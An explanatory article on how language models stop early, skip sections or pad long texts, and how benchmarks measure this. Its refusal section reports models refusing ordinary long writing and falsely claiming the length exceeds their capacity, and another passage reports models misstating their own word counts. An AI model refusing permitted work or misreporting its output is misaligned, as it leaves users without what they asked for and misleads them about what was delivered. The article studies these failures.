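# How language models fail at long-form generation: early stopping, skipped sections and how these failures are measured

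## How a language model writes and ends a long text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write long texts, but they often leave out part of what the user asked for. Suppose a user asks for a diary of 40 numbered days, with 200 words for each day. The model may write ten days, add a polite closing line and stop, which is called premature termination. Or it may write the first few days in order and then jump to day 40, which is called section skipping. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes both failures. In one of its test cases, also a 40-section diary, the small model Qwen2.5-7B jumped from an early section to the last.

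Both failures relate to how a model produces text, one small piece at a time, and to what makes it stop.

### Writing one token at a time

The small pieces are tokens. A token can be a single character, a short word or part of a longer word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so 75 words take about 100 tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range of 60 to 80 English words for 100 tokens. The ratio varies by model and language, so any conversion from words to tokens is an estimate.

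At each step the model takes in the prompt together with everything it has written so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting discussed again below. The software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The full diary takes more than ten thousand rounds of this. The software doesn't check how many days are still missing, so that number can affect what is written only through the scores the model gives.

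The vocabulary contains an end-of-sequence token, which the reader never sees. The model scores it at every step like any other token, and the reply ends when the software picks it. At most steps the end token has almost no chance of being picked, because texts rarely end mid-sentence. The risk of stopping early comes mainly at the ends of sections, where a finished text could plausibly stop.

The risk of stopping early builds up over a long text. Suppose the end token had a probability of 2% after each of the first 39 days and zero anywhere else. The chance of reaching day 40 would be 0.98³⁹, or about 45%. At 5%, it would be about 14%. These invented figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since real probabilities change from one section to the next. A single choice can also cause the model to skip sections. After day 6, for example, it might pick 40 instead of 7 for the next heading and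 continue from there.

Sampling means picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one way of sending requests to its models, gives a range from 0 to 2, with lower values for more predictable text. For example, at temperature 1 a step might have only two candidates, the end token at 2% and a token that begins the next day at 98%. Raising the temperature to 2 would lift the end token to 12.5%, and lowering it to 0.5 would cut it to about 0.04%. The same page describes top_p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. At temperature 1, a top_p of 0.9 would exclude the end token in this example.

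Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, and sampling becomes equivalent to this as the temperature approaches zero. Greedy decoding removes randomness but does not prevent early stopping. If the end token scores highest after day 10, even by a tiny margin, every greedy run will stop there.

With sampling, the same prompt can yield 40 days on one run and 12 on the next. Researchers cannot always switch sampling off. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models keep to a requested length, could set a temperature of 0.8 for the models without a reasoning mode. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra accepts no temperature setting while its reasoning is on, according to LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenAI has also deprecated its seed setting, which was meant to make output repeatable but did not guarantee it. A single run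 of such a model is therefore weak evidence about how long its replies usually are.

A model learns when to end a reply largely through instruction tuning, in which developers take a model already trained on raw text and train it further on requests paired with good replies. Each of those replies has an ending, so the model learns how long replies usually are as well as what they contain. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues attributes models' trouble with long texts partly to a shortage of long examples.

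### How a reply ends, and what the stop reason records

In a conversation, the end token also marks the end of the model's turn, when the user can reply. The model processes a chat as one long sequence of tokens with markers for who is speaking, and instruction tuning trains it to end its turn where a person would expect to answer. A chat model may therefore write ten days of a longer diary, ask whether the user would like the rest, and then produce the same end token it would produce after finishing the whole diary.

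Anthropic's developer guide *Stop reasons and fallback* describes an extreme case. The company's Claude models sometimes return an empty reply, two or three tokens long, typically after a tool such as a calculator has sent back a result. One cause, according to Anthropic, is that user text follows every tool result in the conversation, so Claude ends its turn to fit the pattern. Sending the empty reply back unchanged does not help. Anthropic recommends changing this layout and, if that fails, adding a new user message that asks Claude to continue.

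Generation can also end without the end token. A reply is cut off when it reaches the output limit, the maximum number of tokens it may contain, even if the text is unfinished. The software also halts generation when the model writes a stop string, a piece of text that the developer specified in advance. A safety filter can also block a reply or cut it off partway.

Programs send requests to a model through its provider's API, which returns a stop reason with each finished reply. The values below are from Anthropic's guide, OpenAI's *Chat* reference and Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)*.

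| What ended the reply | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model produced the end token | `end_turn` | `stop` | `STOP` |
| The model wrote a stop string | `stop_sequence` | `stop` | `STOP` |
| The reply reached the output limit | `max_tokens` | `length` | `MAX_TOKENS` |
| A safety or content filter intervened | `refusal` | `content_filter` | `SAFETY`, or `RECITATION` for possible copyright problems |

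Anthropic has another stop-reason value for a reply that fills the model's context window, which holds both the prompt and the reply. Anthropic and OpenAI also mark replies in which the model stops to call a tool.

OpenAI and Google Cloud return the same value whether the model ends with its end token or a stop string, which can hide a failure. In their story task, He and colleagues ask the model to end the document with a line containing the word "Finished". If a tester registers that line as a stop string, OpenAI leaves it out of the returned text, so a complete diary and one that broke off on day 10 would both come back with `stop` and without the closing line. Anthropic returns different values for the two cases and reports which stop string the model wrote. With OpenAI and Google Cloud, it is safer to leave the line unregistered and look for it in the text.

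A stop reason shows whether the model ended the reply or something else cut it off, but not whether the text is complete. Anthropic's `end_turn` means that Claude completed the reply naturally. A diary that ends after day 10 with a friendly remark gets this value, and so does one that runs from day 6 to day 40 and closes properly. A diary that stops on day 10 is evidence of premature termination if the stop reason is `end_turn`, but not if it is `max_tokens`.

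Anthropic's `refusal` stop reason comes from safety classifiers, separate programs that screen for unsafe content. Zhang and colleagues found that some models responded to long requests with refusals or false statements that they could not write so much. These replies are ordinary text followed by an end token, so the stop reason will normally show a natural ending, and finding the refusal requires reading the reply.

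### From sections to tokens

Before counting a short text as a model failure, a tester should check that the full text would have fit within the model's limits. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the reply. The output limit applies only to the reply and is usually much smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of 1 million tokens and an output limit of 128,000 for each of its current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to Claude Haiku 5.5. The older Claude Opus 4 had a context window of 200,000 tokens and an output limit of 32,000.

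Google's output limits are lower. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) model card lists a context window of up to 1 million tokens and an output limit of 64,000 tokens. AI Toolbox, a third-party site, lists 65,536 output tokens by default for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. A model advertised with a million-token window can therefore read far more than it can write in one reply.

The diary comes to 40 × 200 = 8,000 words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 10,700 tokens, or roughly 11,000 with the headings. Google's rule of thumb gives a range of 10,000 to 13,300 tokens. To estimate the tokens for any section target (the number of numbered sections the prompt asks for), multiply the target by the words in each section and divide by 0.75.

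| Sections of 200 words | Words | Tokens, roughly | Share of a 128,000-token limit | Share of a 65,536-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1% | 2% |
| 40 | 8,000 | 11,000 | 8% | 16% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 27,000 | 21% | 41% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 133,000 | 104% | 203% |

The diary fits easily into one reply from any of these current models. A model that stops after day 10 has written about 2,700 tokens, some 2% of what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 may produce, so the documented output limit cannot be why it stopped. The limit could sometimes be the reason with older models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, from early 2025, allowed 8,192 output tokens, or about 6,100 words, and would have reached that limit around day 31 however well it followed the request.

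Reasoning models write hidden working before the visible answer, and OpenAI counts those tokens towards the maximum that a developer sets for the reply. Developers can also set that maximum far below what the model supports. Several sample requests in Anthropic's guide set it to 1,024 tokens, enough for about 770 words. A developer who copied that line and asked for the diary would get a text that stopped partway through day 4, with `max_tokens` as the stop reason. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by allowing every model 65,536 tokens, or its own maximum if that was lower.

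For the longest requests, the output limit does become the obstacle. The tasks set by He and colleagues call for as many as 500 chapters and up to 100,000 words. By the estimate above, a 128,000-token reply has room for about 480 sections of 200 words, or fewer if the model reasons first, so no model with that limit could write all 500 at full length in a single reply.

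## What early stopping and skipped sections look like

When a 40-day diary ends on day 10 with a natural stop reason, the model ended the reply itself. Some of these replies stop without comment, some close with a polite remark or an offer to write more, and some say that the requested length is impossible. Other replies reach day 40 but skip most of the days before it, or include the headings with very little text. The outputs described here come from models of 2024 and 2025. They show what the failures look like, but they are weak evidence of how often the newest models fail.

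### Replies that stop early

He and colleagues print nearly all of one output that stopped early. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, for 40 sections. It wrote a title, "The Whispering Echoes", and began a fantasy story about a woman named Evelyn. The first two chapters have about 70 words each. The third breaks off mid-sentence after the word "Yet". The next word is "user", followed by a request for more details about the creatures Evelyn meets. The output ends there, after three of the 40 sections.

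Nobody had typed that request. The model seems to have written the marker for a user's turn and then the message itself. He and colleagues regard this as the direct cause of the stop. This is plausible because in many chat formats the same end token closes a user's message and a model's reply, so finishing the invented request would also end the output.

A closing remark is harder to spot than an invented question because it can look like a proper ending. He and colleagues give "I hope these sections are helpful" as a typical last line from a model that stops after 10 of 40 sections. Chat models often end complete answers the same way, and the line doesn't include the number of sections, so a reader who hasn't counted them has no reason to suspect that any are missing.

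Many early stops come without any remark from the model, and they can happen even when the requested text is short. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to list and explain eight challenges in aligning AI with human values. It gave only five, in 299 words, which is far below any output limit. Asked for a 1,000-word essay on the economic impacts of climate change, GPT-4o wrote 326 words and a DeepSeek reasoning model wrote 130. When Ma and Liu added an instruction to be exhaustive and raised the temperature, GPT-4o's essay grew to 988 words, so it could write at that length. The study is small, with three prompts and one reported response for each prompt and setting.

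A text that stops early can also have a well-made ending. *HelloBench* (Que, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models on long writing tasks and printed some of the failures. GPT-4o was asked for an article of at least 4,000 words on technology, but it wrote 2,204 and ended with the hope of a better world for generations to come. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked for at least 8,000 words on whether sporting events should be free, and it reached an orderly conclusion after 2,720. Both texts were more than 40% shorter than required, but their closing lines give no sign of it.

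Que and colleagues classify the failures they saw as repetition, rejection of the request, "perception error in length", or meaningless text. They place the two essays above under perception error, meaning that the model misjudges how much it has written. They measure the average gap between the words requested and the words delivered. For GPT-4o, the gap was 474 words when they asked for 2,000 and 14,632 words when they asked for 16,000. These figures show that the essays were too short, but not that the model misjudged their length, because a model that stopped for any other reason would leave the same gap.

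Zhang and colleagues tested the misjudgement more directly by asking models to end each reply with its actual word count. Most models gave a count closer to the requested length than the true count was. GLM-4-9B-Chat, an open model from 2024, gave counts that matched the instructions even when its texts did not. A model's statement that its reply is long enough is therefore weak evidence.

Some models stop early and offer to continue. In one of the outputs Zhang and colleagues collected, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, began an 8,192-word story and proposed to continue it in later parts. In a chat, the user can accept the offer with one more message, but a program that sends a single request and saves the reply gets only a fragment.

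Offers of this kind still concern developers. OpenAI's *prompt guidance* for GPT-6.2 includes wording that tells the model not to stop after describing what it could do, not to offer to do the work, and not to give a partial answer unless it cannot proceed. OpenAI gives no failure rates with this wording, so it suggests only that the company considers the habit worth guarding against in a current model.

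### Refusals and claims that the length is impossible

Other models start their reply by refusing the requested length. Zhang and colleagues call such replies "lazy strategies" and count two kinds, both of which contain a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "platform limitations". A direct refusal has fewer than 100 words, while a refusal with attempt has more, usually because the model goes on to write an outline or a shorter version.

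In one published refusal, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, replied with a single sentence: "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to produce an output that long." GPT-4o replied that an 8,192-word script was beyond the practical scope of the platform, and offered to brainstorm or write a shorter scene. Qwen2.5-7B apologised, called the length unreasonable for a single response, and then wrote a shorter story.

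Some of these statements are false. o1-mini told a user that 8,192 words exceeded the capacity of a single response. A text of that length takes about 10,900 tokens, and according to Que and colleagues, o1-mini could write up to 65,536 tokens and the test allowed it that many. Gemini 2.0 Flash also cited a length limit, but its claim was closer to the truth because its maximum output was 8,192 tokens.

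Models sometimes refuse because the requested length seems unsuitable, without claiming that they can't produce it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, declined to write a summary of 8,192 Chinese characters on the grounds that a summary should be concise and this one would be far too long for its source. In a test by Que and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B responded that 16,000 words was excessive for a standard essay, then wrote a shorter one. The user still doesn't get the requested text, but a reader might agree with both objections, and checking the model's output limit won't show whether they are sound.

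Refusals become more common as requests get longer. Zhang and colleagues found almost none when they asked for exact lengths of up to 1,024 words. At 4,096 words the rate was below 5% for most models. At 8,192 words the average passed 10%, and o1-mini and o3-mini came close to 50%. Most of o3-mini's cases were outright refusals, while o1-mini usually wrote part of the text. Llama models had the lowest rates at every length. Que and colleagues found that the rejection rate of Yi-Large, a Chinese model from 2024, rose from 35.8% for requests of 2,000 words to 68.3% for requests of 16,000.

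Both sets of rates are rough because they depend on matching phrases. Que and colleagues counted a Yi-Large reply as a rejection if it began with "Given the constraints of this platform". Their printed example of a Yi-Large refusal begins with "I'm sorry", so their count would have missed it, and the true rate is probably higher. The list used by Zhang and colleagues could overcount instead, since it would flag a long story in which one character says sorry to another. The near-zero rates for shorter requests suggest that such false alarms were rare, although a longer story has more room for apologies.

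### Replies that jump to the last section

The clearest example of section skipping also comes from He and colleagues, who again asked for 40 sections. The model wrote a story called "Echoes of Eternity". It wrote Chapters 1 to 10 in order, then skipped to Chapter 40 and printed the end marker that the prompt asked for. The reply contains 11 of the 40 sections.

The plot makes the gap easy to miss. Chapter 10 moves ahead by some years, and Lila founds a museum of historical records. In Chapter 40 she is near the end of her life, sits alone in the museum's grand hall and closes her eyes. A reader who ignored the chapter numbers could take this for a complete, fast-paced story. He et al. call the behaviour "lazy" because the reply ends at the right chapter number without the chapters in between. They link it to a spike in the model's attention just before the jump.

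The labels on the two stories are probably wrong. He and colleagues present both as replies to a prompt for a 40-day diary, and they list "task mismatch" as an additional failure in each case because the model wrote fantasy fiction. But both look like replies to the simple story prompt. Each printed prompt ends with an opening line for the model to continue. The diary prompt asks for the diary of someone named Jeff and ends with a date heading for Day 1. The simple story prompt asks for chapters and ends with the word "Title" after a row of symbols. Both outputs have that title line, symbols included, and are divided into chapters, and Jeff does not appear in the printed passages of either.

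Qwen2.5-7B may have received the diary prompt and happened to produce the opening line of a different prompt, but a labelling mistake seems much more likely. Such a mistake would not change the main findings, because the first output still stops in its third chapter and the jump to Chapter 40 fits a request for 40 sections under either prompt. But the supposed task mismatch is not good evidence that the model ignored what kind of text it had to write.

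### Replies that only look complete

A skipped section leaves a gap in the numbering, but some shortcuts do not. A model could put 29 days under one heading, "Days 11 to 39", with a paragraph about Jeff's routine. It could write that the remaining chapters follow the same pattern. In a library of Python functions, it could write the names and descriptions and fill each body with `pass`, a statement that does nothing. These examples are invented. Neither Que and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues have a category for merged ranges, placeholders or omitted code, so their rates do not show how common these are.

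In the closest documented cases, the model provides an outline instead of the text. DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, answered a Chinese request for 8,192 characters with a note that platform limits prevented it from writing the full text. It supplied a framework with some sample chapters that the user could expand to the required length. The heading of the first chapter gives its length as 1,800 characters. Zhang and colleagues classify this reply as a "refusal with attempt", and the note at the top makes it easy to recognise. Without the note, a reader might think the figure in the heading was the length of a finished chapter.

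Similar stand-ins are harmless in a plan, though in the visible reply they would be placeholders. Zhang and colleagues print the hidden reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for one 8,192-word story. It lists nine bracketed parts, such as an introduction of about 1,000 words, with planned lengths that add up to 8,200 words. The model then begins to draft.

Whether an omission matters depends partly on what the reader can reconstruct. *Beyond Truncation* (2026), a study of when models can safely leave text out, borrows a rule from linguistics that a speaker may drop words only if the listener can recover them from what is already there. It applies the rule by testing whether the text on the page logically implies the missing text. By that standard, a note that floors 12 to 20 have the same layout as floor 11 could be acceptable in a description of a building, but a note that chapters 12 to 20 continue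 in the same manner could not, because the reader can't work out what happens in them. The prompts of He and colleagues set a minimum length for each floor or chapter and forbid omissions, so even the note about the floors would break their instructions.

In the simple version of their function-writing task, He and colleagues ask for each function's name, parameters, return type and comments, but not its body, although their example includes one. They ask for an implementation only in the complex version. A model that wrote 100 headers with empty bodies would arguably satisfy the simple prompt's wording. Each function would also run without an error, so a tester would have to check what it returns.

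Published results show headings with little text under them, though only as averages. He et al. ran Qwen2.5-7B with greedy decoding and counted both words and sections. When asked for 50 sections, the model wrote 14.2 on average, with 612 words in total. When asked for 100, it wrote 10.3, with 445 words. It averaged about 43 words per section in both cases. Their accuracy scores for the 100-section task imply a target of 20,000 words, or 200 per section, so the model wrote about 10% of the requested sections but only about 2% of the requested words.

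A section can also have a heading and a reasonable length but leave out what the user asked for. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,400 replies from Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, with its reasoning mode on. GPT-5 labelled the failures and the researchers checked the labels. Of 1,233 failures, 375 were cases of "selective instruction execution", in which the model did the easy parts of a prompt and ignored the harder requirements. Another 156 were missing facts, for example in a biography that had to include every fact on a list. The tasks did not ask for numbered chapters, so these figures don't measure how often models skip sections, but they suggest that counting headings would miss a large share of the failures in long replies.

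Repetition loops can fill the space where sections should be. In the third case that He and colleagues print, a story about a woman named Eliza and a mysterious stone is normal up to Chapter 18. In Chapters 19 and 20, the sentences become ungrammatical strings of loosely related words. Chapter 21 turns into a list of praise, with "greatly esteemed" repeated every few words among phrases like "highly revered" and "universally acclaimed". Que and colleagues treat meaningless text and repetition as separate error modes, but in this story the first leads into the second.

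The text in a loop can change from one repetition to the next. One story by Suri-I-ORPO, a 2024 model trained for long output, repeats a scene in which soldiers look at each other nervously and a man tells them what they must stop. The threat changes from the end of the world to the Antichrist to Satan. In a numbered list of music to play while coding, the same model repeats the musician Tim Hecker from item 13 onward. The numbers rise correctly to 29, then jump to 39 and stay there. A program that checked only for the next number would count every item up to 29 as delivered.

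The measured rates therefore depend on the method. Que and colleagues found that over 43% of Suri-I-ORPO's replies to one group of writing tasks contained a sentence that occurred three or more times. Their method would probably miss the list of praise in Eliza's story, because the list has no complete sentences to compare. A study by He and colleagues measured repeated three-word sequences instead. In their unmodified base model, the repetition rate averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. A spread this wide suggests that some replies were almost entirely loops while others had few repeats.

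### Telling the forms apart

The end of the text, the stop reason and a list of the headings are usually enough to identify the failure. The stop reasons below are typical.

| What the reader finds | Likely failure | Stop reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text breaks off mid-sentence | Cut-off | Output limit | Whether a higher limit yields the rest |
| A question in the user's voice | Early stop with an invented user turn | Natural end | Whether the user really sent it |
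| A finished section with a number below the target | Early stop | Natural end | The last number against the section target |
| An apology or a mention of limits | Refusal | Natural end | The model's documented output limit |
| The right last number, with others missing | Section skipping | Natural end | All headings, in order |
| All the numbers, but some sections very short | Placeholders or thin sections | Natural end | The words in each section |
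| The same phrases again and again | Repetition loop | Often the output limit | The text of the last few sections |

The stop reason matters most for cut-offs, because a reply that reached its token limit can look like one the model abandoned. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures, counts a reply as truncated if its stop reason is `length`. With a budget of 7,168 tokens, 12.3% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, were truncated. The rate was 26.1% for tasks in the programming language Go and 2.2% for shell scripts, probably because Go takes more text.

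Reasoning models can reach their token limit before they complete the visible answer. In 210 of the failures that Xiao and colleagues counted, Qwen3-32B did not finish its hidden reasoning. It often repeated large parts of the input in that reasoning, which left too few tokens for the answer. The user sees a very short reply, even though the model has generated a lot of text.

Skipping is harder to notice than stopping because the text still has the usual signs of being complete. A diary that stops on day 10 ends with the wrong heading number, but Lila's story has the right last number, a closing scene, the requested end marker and, most likely, a natural stop reason. A user who looks at the first and last pages will find Chapter 1 and Chapter 40. A program that searches for the end marker will accept the file, and one that takes the highest chapter number as the count will report 40. The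 total length reveals the skip, but only to someone who knows roughly how long 40 chapters should be.

Skipping is also harder to repair than an early stop. After an early stop, the user can ask the model to continue, but this doesn't work after a skip because the ending is already written. The user has to notice the gap and ask for Chapters 11 to 39 by number, and the new chapters must lead up to an ending that the model wrote without them.

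## How delivered sections are counted against the number requested

A reader can find missing chapters in a story by listing the chapter numbers. Benchmarks do something similar with a program that reduces a long text to a list of section numbers or a word count, then use a formula to convert that result into a score. Either step can leave out information about a failure, so the score may not reflect it.

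The formulas are easiest to compare on a single example. Suppose a user asks for Jeff's diary again, with 40 days of 200 words each (8,000 words in total), and gets one of these four replies:

- Output A has days 1 to 10 at full length and then stops, after 2,000 words.
- Output B has days 1 to 10 and then day 40, all at full length, for 2,200 words.
- Output C has all 40 headings but only 20 words under each, for 800 words.
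- Output D has days 1 to 18 at full length. The text under day 18 then turns into a loop of repeated phrases, which runs until the reply reaches 8,000 words.

These outputs are invented, and their word counts exclude the headings. B is structured like Lila's story, and D resembles the story about Eliza that ended in a list of praise.

### From raw text to a list of section numbers

To count the sections, a program first splits the text at its headings. *LongGenBench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2024) sets tasks such as a year of weekly diary entries or the design of a 100-floor skyscraper. The model is instructed to separate the entries with `#*#`, so the program can split the text there. He and colleagues use the same symbols in their prompts.

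Models don't always copy the marker. In Lila's story, as He and colleagues print it, only the title has the symbols, and the chapters have plain headings such as "Chapter 10". A program that looked only for the symbols would find no chapters in a reply that contains 11. Eliza's story has the symbols, but its headings shorten "Chapter" to "Ch", so a search for the full word would miss them. A tester should therefore read some of the replies before trusting a count of zero.

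The count can also miss the first section. Both groups end their diary prompts with the heading for the first entry, so the reply starts with that entry's text and has no heading above it. A program that counts headings in the reply alone will count one section too few unless the tester puts the first heading back.

Something similar may have affected published scores. In the function-writing task set by He and colleagues, the prompt contains the whole first function as an example. DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, scored 80% when asked for 5 functions, 90% for 10 and 95% for 20, with no variation between runs. Those scores are exactly 4 of 5, 9 of 10 and 19 of 20. Most likely the model started from function 2, and the program counted only the functions the model wrote. The error lowers the score by 20 percentage points at a target of 5 but by only one point at a target of 100, so it makes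 short tasks look harder than they were.

Next, the program reads the number in each heading. It can use a regular expression, a pattern that matches, for example, any line beginning with "Day" and a number. The pattern should match only at the start of a line, because Jeff might write on day 5 that he is looking forward to Day 12. It also has to match numbers written as words. The tester has to decide in advance whether a merged heading such as "Days 11 to 39" counts as 29 sections, one or none.

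The program then removes duplicates and any numbers outside the requested range. Suppose the loop in output D repeated the heading "Day 18" along with the text, so that the heading appeared 23 times. With the 17 earlier headings, the reply would have 40 headings, and a simple count would make the diary look complete even though only 18 of the numbers are distinct.

A table of contents causes a different kind of double counting. If a reply opens with a list of all 40 days and then stops after day 10, a program that looks for headings will count all 40 days as delivered. The program can avoid this by counting a heading only if text follows it, though the tester still has to choose how much text is enough.

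### Completion rate

The completion rate compares the cleaned list with the section target. Wu and colleagues define it as the number of completed subtasks divided by the total number of subtasks, where a subtask is one entry, floor or city block. For numbered sections this becomes:

completion rate = distinct sections delivered / section target × 100%

Output A scores 10/40 (25%) and output B scores 11/40 (27.5%). The scores are almost the same, although the failures differ and output B is harder to repair.

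Output D gets 45%, which correctly counts the 18 days it contains but doesn't reflect the loop. Output C gets 100%. Wu and colleagues ask for at least 150 or 200 words per entry in their prompts, but the formula sets no minimum, so a heading with a single sentence can count as a completed subtask.

### Length deviation, length score and mean length accuracy

Word counts would expose output C immediately. Zhang and colleagues, whose LIFEBench tests requests for a given number of words, leave sections out altogether and compute the length deviation:

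LD = (words written − words requested) / words requested

A deviation of −0.75 means the text is 75% too short. The word count is the number of English words plus the number of Chinese characters. The pattern for English words matches letters, digits and apostrophes but not hyphens, so "well-known" counts as two words. A heading such as "Day 7" also counts as two words. The 40 headings would add 1% to the requested length in a full diary, but 10% to the 800 words of text in output C.

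Zhang and colleagues then convert the deviation into a length score between 0 and 100:

LS = 100 · e^(5·LD) if the text is too short

LS = 100 · e^(−2·LD) if the text is too long or exactly right

A text that is 10% too short gets 61 points, while one that is 10% too long gets 82, because a user can delete extra words but would have to write the missing ones. The score drops quickly at first and then levels off, so a text of half the requested length gets 8 points and an empty one gets 0.7.

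These two formulas apply when the prompt asks for an exact length. If the prompt sets a minimum, any text that reaches it gets 100, and shorter texts get the same score as they would for an exact length. If the prompt sets a maximum, any text below it gets 100. With a maximum of 8,000 words, outputs A, B and C would all score 100, so this version of the score can't detect early stopping.

Zhang and colleagues state the constant for texts that are too long as 2, but their worked examples fit a constant of 3. With a constant of 2, a text 50% over the requested length scores 36.8 points and one 200% over scores 1.8. The worked examples give 22.3 and 0.2. It is unclear which value produced the published averages, so recomputed scores may not match them. The scores for texts that are too short, which matter more here, agree with the stated formula.

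He and colleagues use a simpler measure in their benchmark, VOLTBench. They run each prompt several times, take the mean length μ, and compare it with the requested length L. The result is the mean length accuracy:

MLA = max(0, 1 − |μ − L| / L) × 100%

This formula gives the same score to a text that is 30% too short and one that is 30% too long. Any mean length of at least twice the requested length scores zero. The table below shows all of these scores for the four outputs, with mean length accuracy calculated as if the model produced the same output on every run.

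| | Output A | Output B | Output C | Output D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 2,000 | 2,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Distinct sections | 10 | 11 | 40 | 18 |
| Completion rate | 25% | 27.5% | 100% | 45% |
| Length deviation | −75% | −72.5% | −90% | 0% |
| Length score | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 100 |
| Mean length accuracy | 25% | 27.5% | 10% | 100% |

Output C has the best completion rate and the worst length scores. Output D gets full marks for length, although 4,400 of its 8,000 words are repeated text. Real models can also score much higher on length than on completion. When He and colleagues asked for 500 chapters, LongWriter-8B, a 2024 model trained for long output, averaged 50,604 words but only 16.5 chapters. Its mean length accuracy was 50.6%, and its completion rate was 3.3%.

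Reporting completion and length together would show that something is wrong with C and D, but it would not distinguish A from B, whose scores are close in every row.

### Telling the four outputs apart

The completion rate uses only part of the information in the list of section numbers. A tester can record three numbers from the list: how many distinct sections there are, how far the numbering runs from section 1 without a gap, and the highest number reached. These three numbers are not an established metric, but together they distinguish the four outputs.

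| | Output A | Output B | Output C | Output D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sections | 10 | 11 | 40 | 18 |
| Unbroken run from section 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 18 |
| Highest number reached | 10 | 40 | 40 | 18 |

For output A, all three numbers are 10, as expected when a model writes in order and stops. For output B, the highest number is 40 but the unbroken run ends at 10, so the model skipped at least one section in between.

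The same numbers divide the missing sections into two groups:

target − distinct = (target − highest) + (highest − distinct)

The first bracket is the number of sections missing after the last one written, and the second is the number skipped before it. Output A is missing 30 sections, all after the end, and Output B is missing 29, all skipped. A reply that contained days 1 to 10 and day 20, then ended, would have 20 sections missing after the end and 9 skipped, so it would show both early stopping and skipping.

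The unbroken run would be a poor score on its own. A diary that lacks only day 7 has 39 of its 40 sections but an unbroken run of 6. The number of distinct sections describes such a reply much better, and the run only shows where the first gap is.

Section numbers also can't show what is under the headings. Output C has the same three numbers as a complete diary, and output D has the same three as a diary that stopped cleanly after day 18. Counting the words in each section reveals both failures. Every section of output C has 20 words instead of 200. In output D, the first 17 sections have 200 words each and the last has 4,600.

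### Planted instructions and the choice of denominator

Some benchmarks also check what the sections contain, using planted instructions that each apply to particular sections. The prompt for the diary might require Jeff to visit the dentist on day 5, lose his keys on day 15, bake bread on day 25 and meet his sister on day 35. A program can then check whether each event appears in that day's entry.

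If the reply never reaches day 25, the tester has to decide whether the missing bread counts as a failure. Wu and colleagues report both answers, under the name "specific task instruction completion", or STIC:

STIC-1 = instructions obeyed / instructions that apply to the sections delivered

STIC-2 = instructions obeyed / all instructions in the prompt

Suppose every section the model writes obeys its instruction. Output A contains only one of the four planted days, day 5, so its STIC-1 is 1/1 (100%) and its STIC-2 is 1/4 (25%). Anyone who saw only STIC-1 would think the model had followed its instructions perfectly.

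| | Output A | Output B | Output C | Output D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted days delivered | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| STIC-1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| STIC-2 | 25% | 25% | 100% | 50% |

Output C gets full marks on both versions because 20 words are enough to mention a dentist. Neither version would show that Output C's entries are a tenth of the requested length.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference between STIC-1 and STIC-2 with a three-floor building. The prompt asks for a coffee shop and a reception desk on floor 1, and a washroom on every floor, which makes five instructions. The model describes a first floor with a coffee shop and a washroom, and a second floor with a washroom, and then stops. It has followed three of the five instructions, so STIC-2 is 3/5. Only four of the instructions apply to the two floors it wrote, so STIC-1 is 3/4. The missing reception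 desk lowers both scores, but the missing third washroom lowers only STIC-2 because the model never wrote floor 3.

The choice of denominator can change which model scores higher. On Wu and colleagues' shorter tasks, which call for about 16,000 tokens, Qwen2-7B scored 27.9% on STIC-1 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.4%, but on STIC-2 Qwen2-7B scored 16.1% and Llama scored 22.0%. Both are small open models from 2024. Qwen2-7B completed an average of only 60% of the sections, compared with 93.5% for Llama, so many of its planted instructions fell in sections it never wrote. Wu and colleagues say they are considering keeping only STIC-2 because it is easier to understand. STIC-2 is more useful to someone who needs the whole document, but STIC-1 helps explain a low STIC-2 score by showing whether the model ignored instructions or never got to them.

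STIC-2 also depends on where the tester puts the instructions. If all four were in the first ten days, outputs A and B would get 100% on both measures. If the fourth were on day 40 instead of day 35, output B's score would rise to 50% because it jumps to the end, while output A's would stay at 25%. Spreading the instructions evenly over the whole text reduces this problem, but checking a few instructions can't replace checking a full list of section numbers.

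Wu and colleagues multiply the completion rate by STIC-2 to get a single score. This counts missing sections twice, because STIC-2 is already lower when sections are missing. Output A would score 25% × 25%, or about 6%, although it contained a quarter of the diary and satisfied the one instruction it reached. The score can be used to rank models, but it does not measure the share of anything the user asked for.

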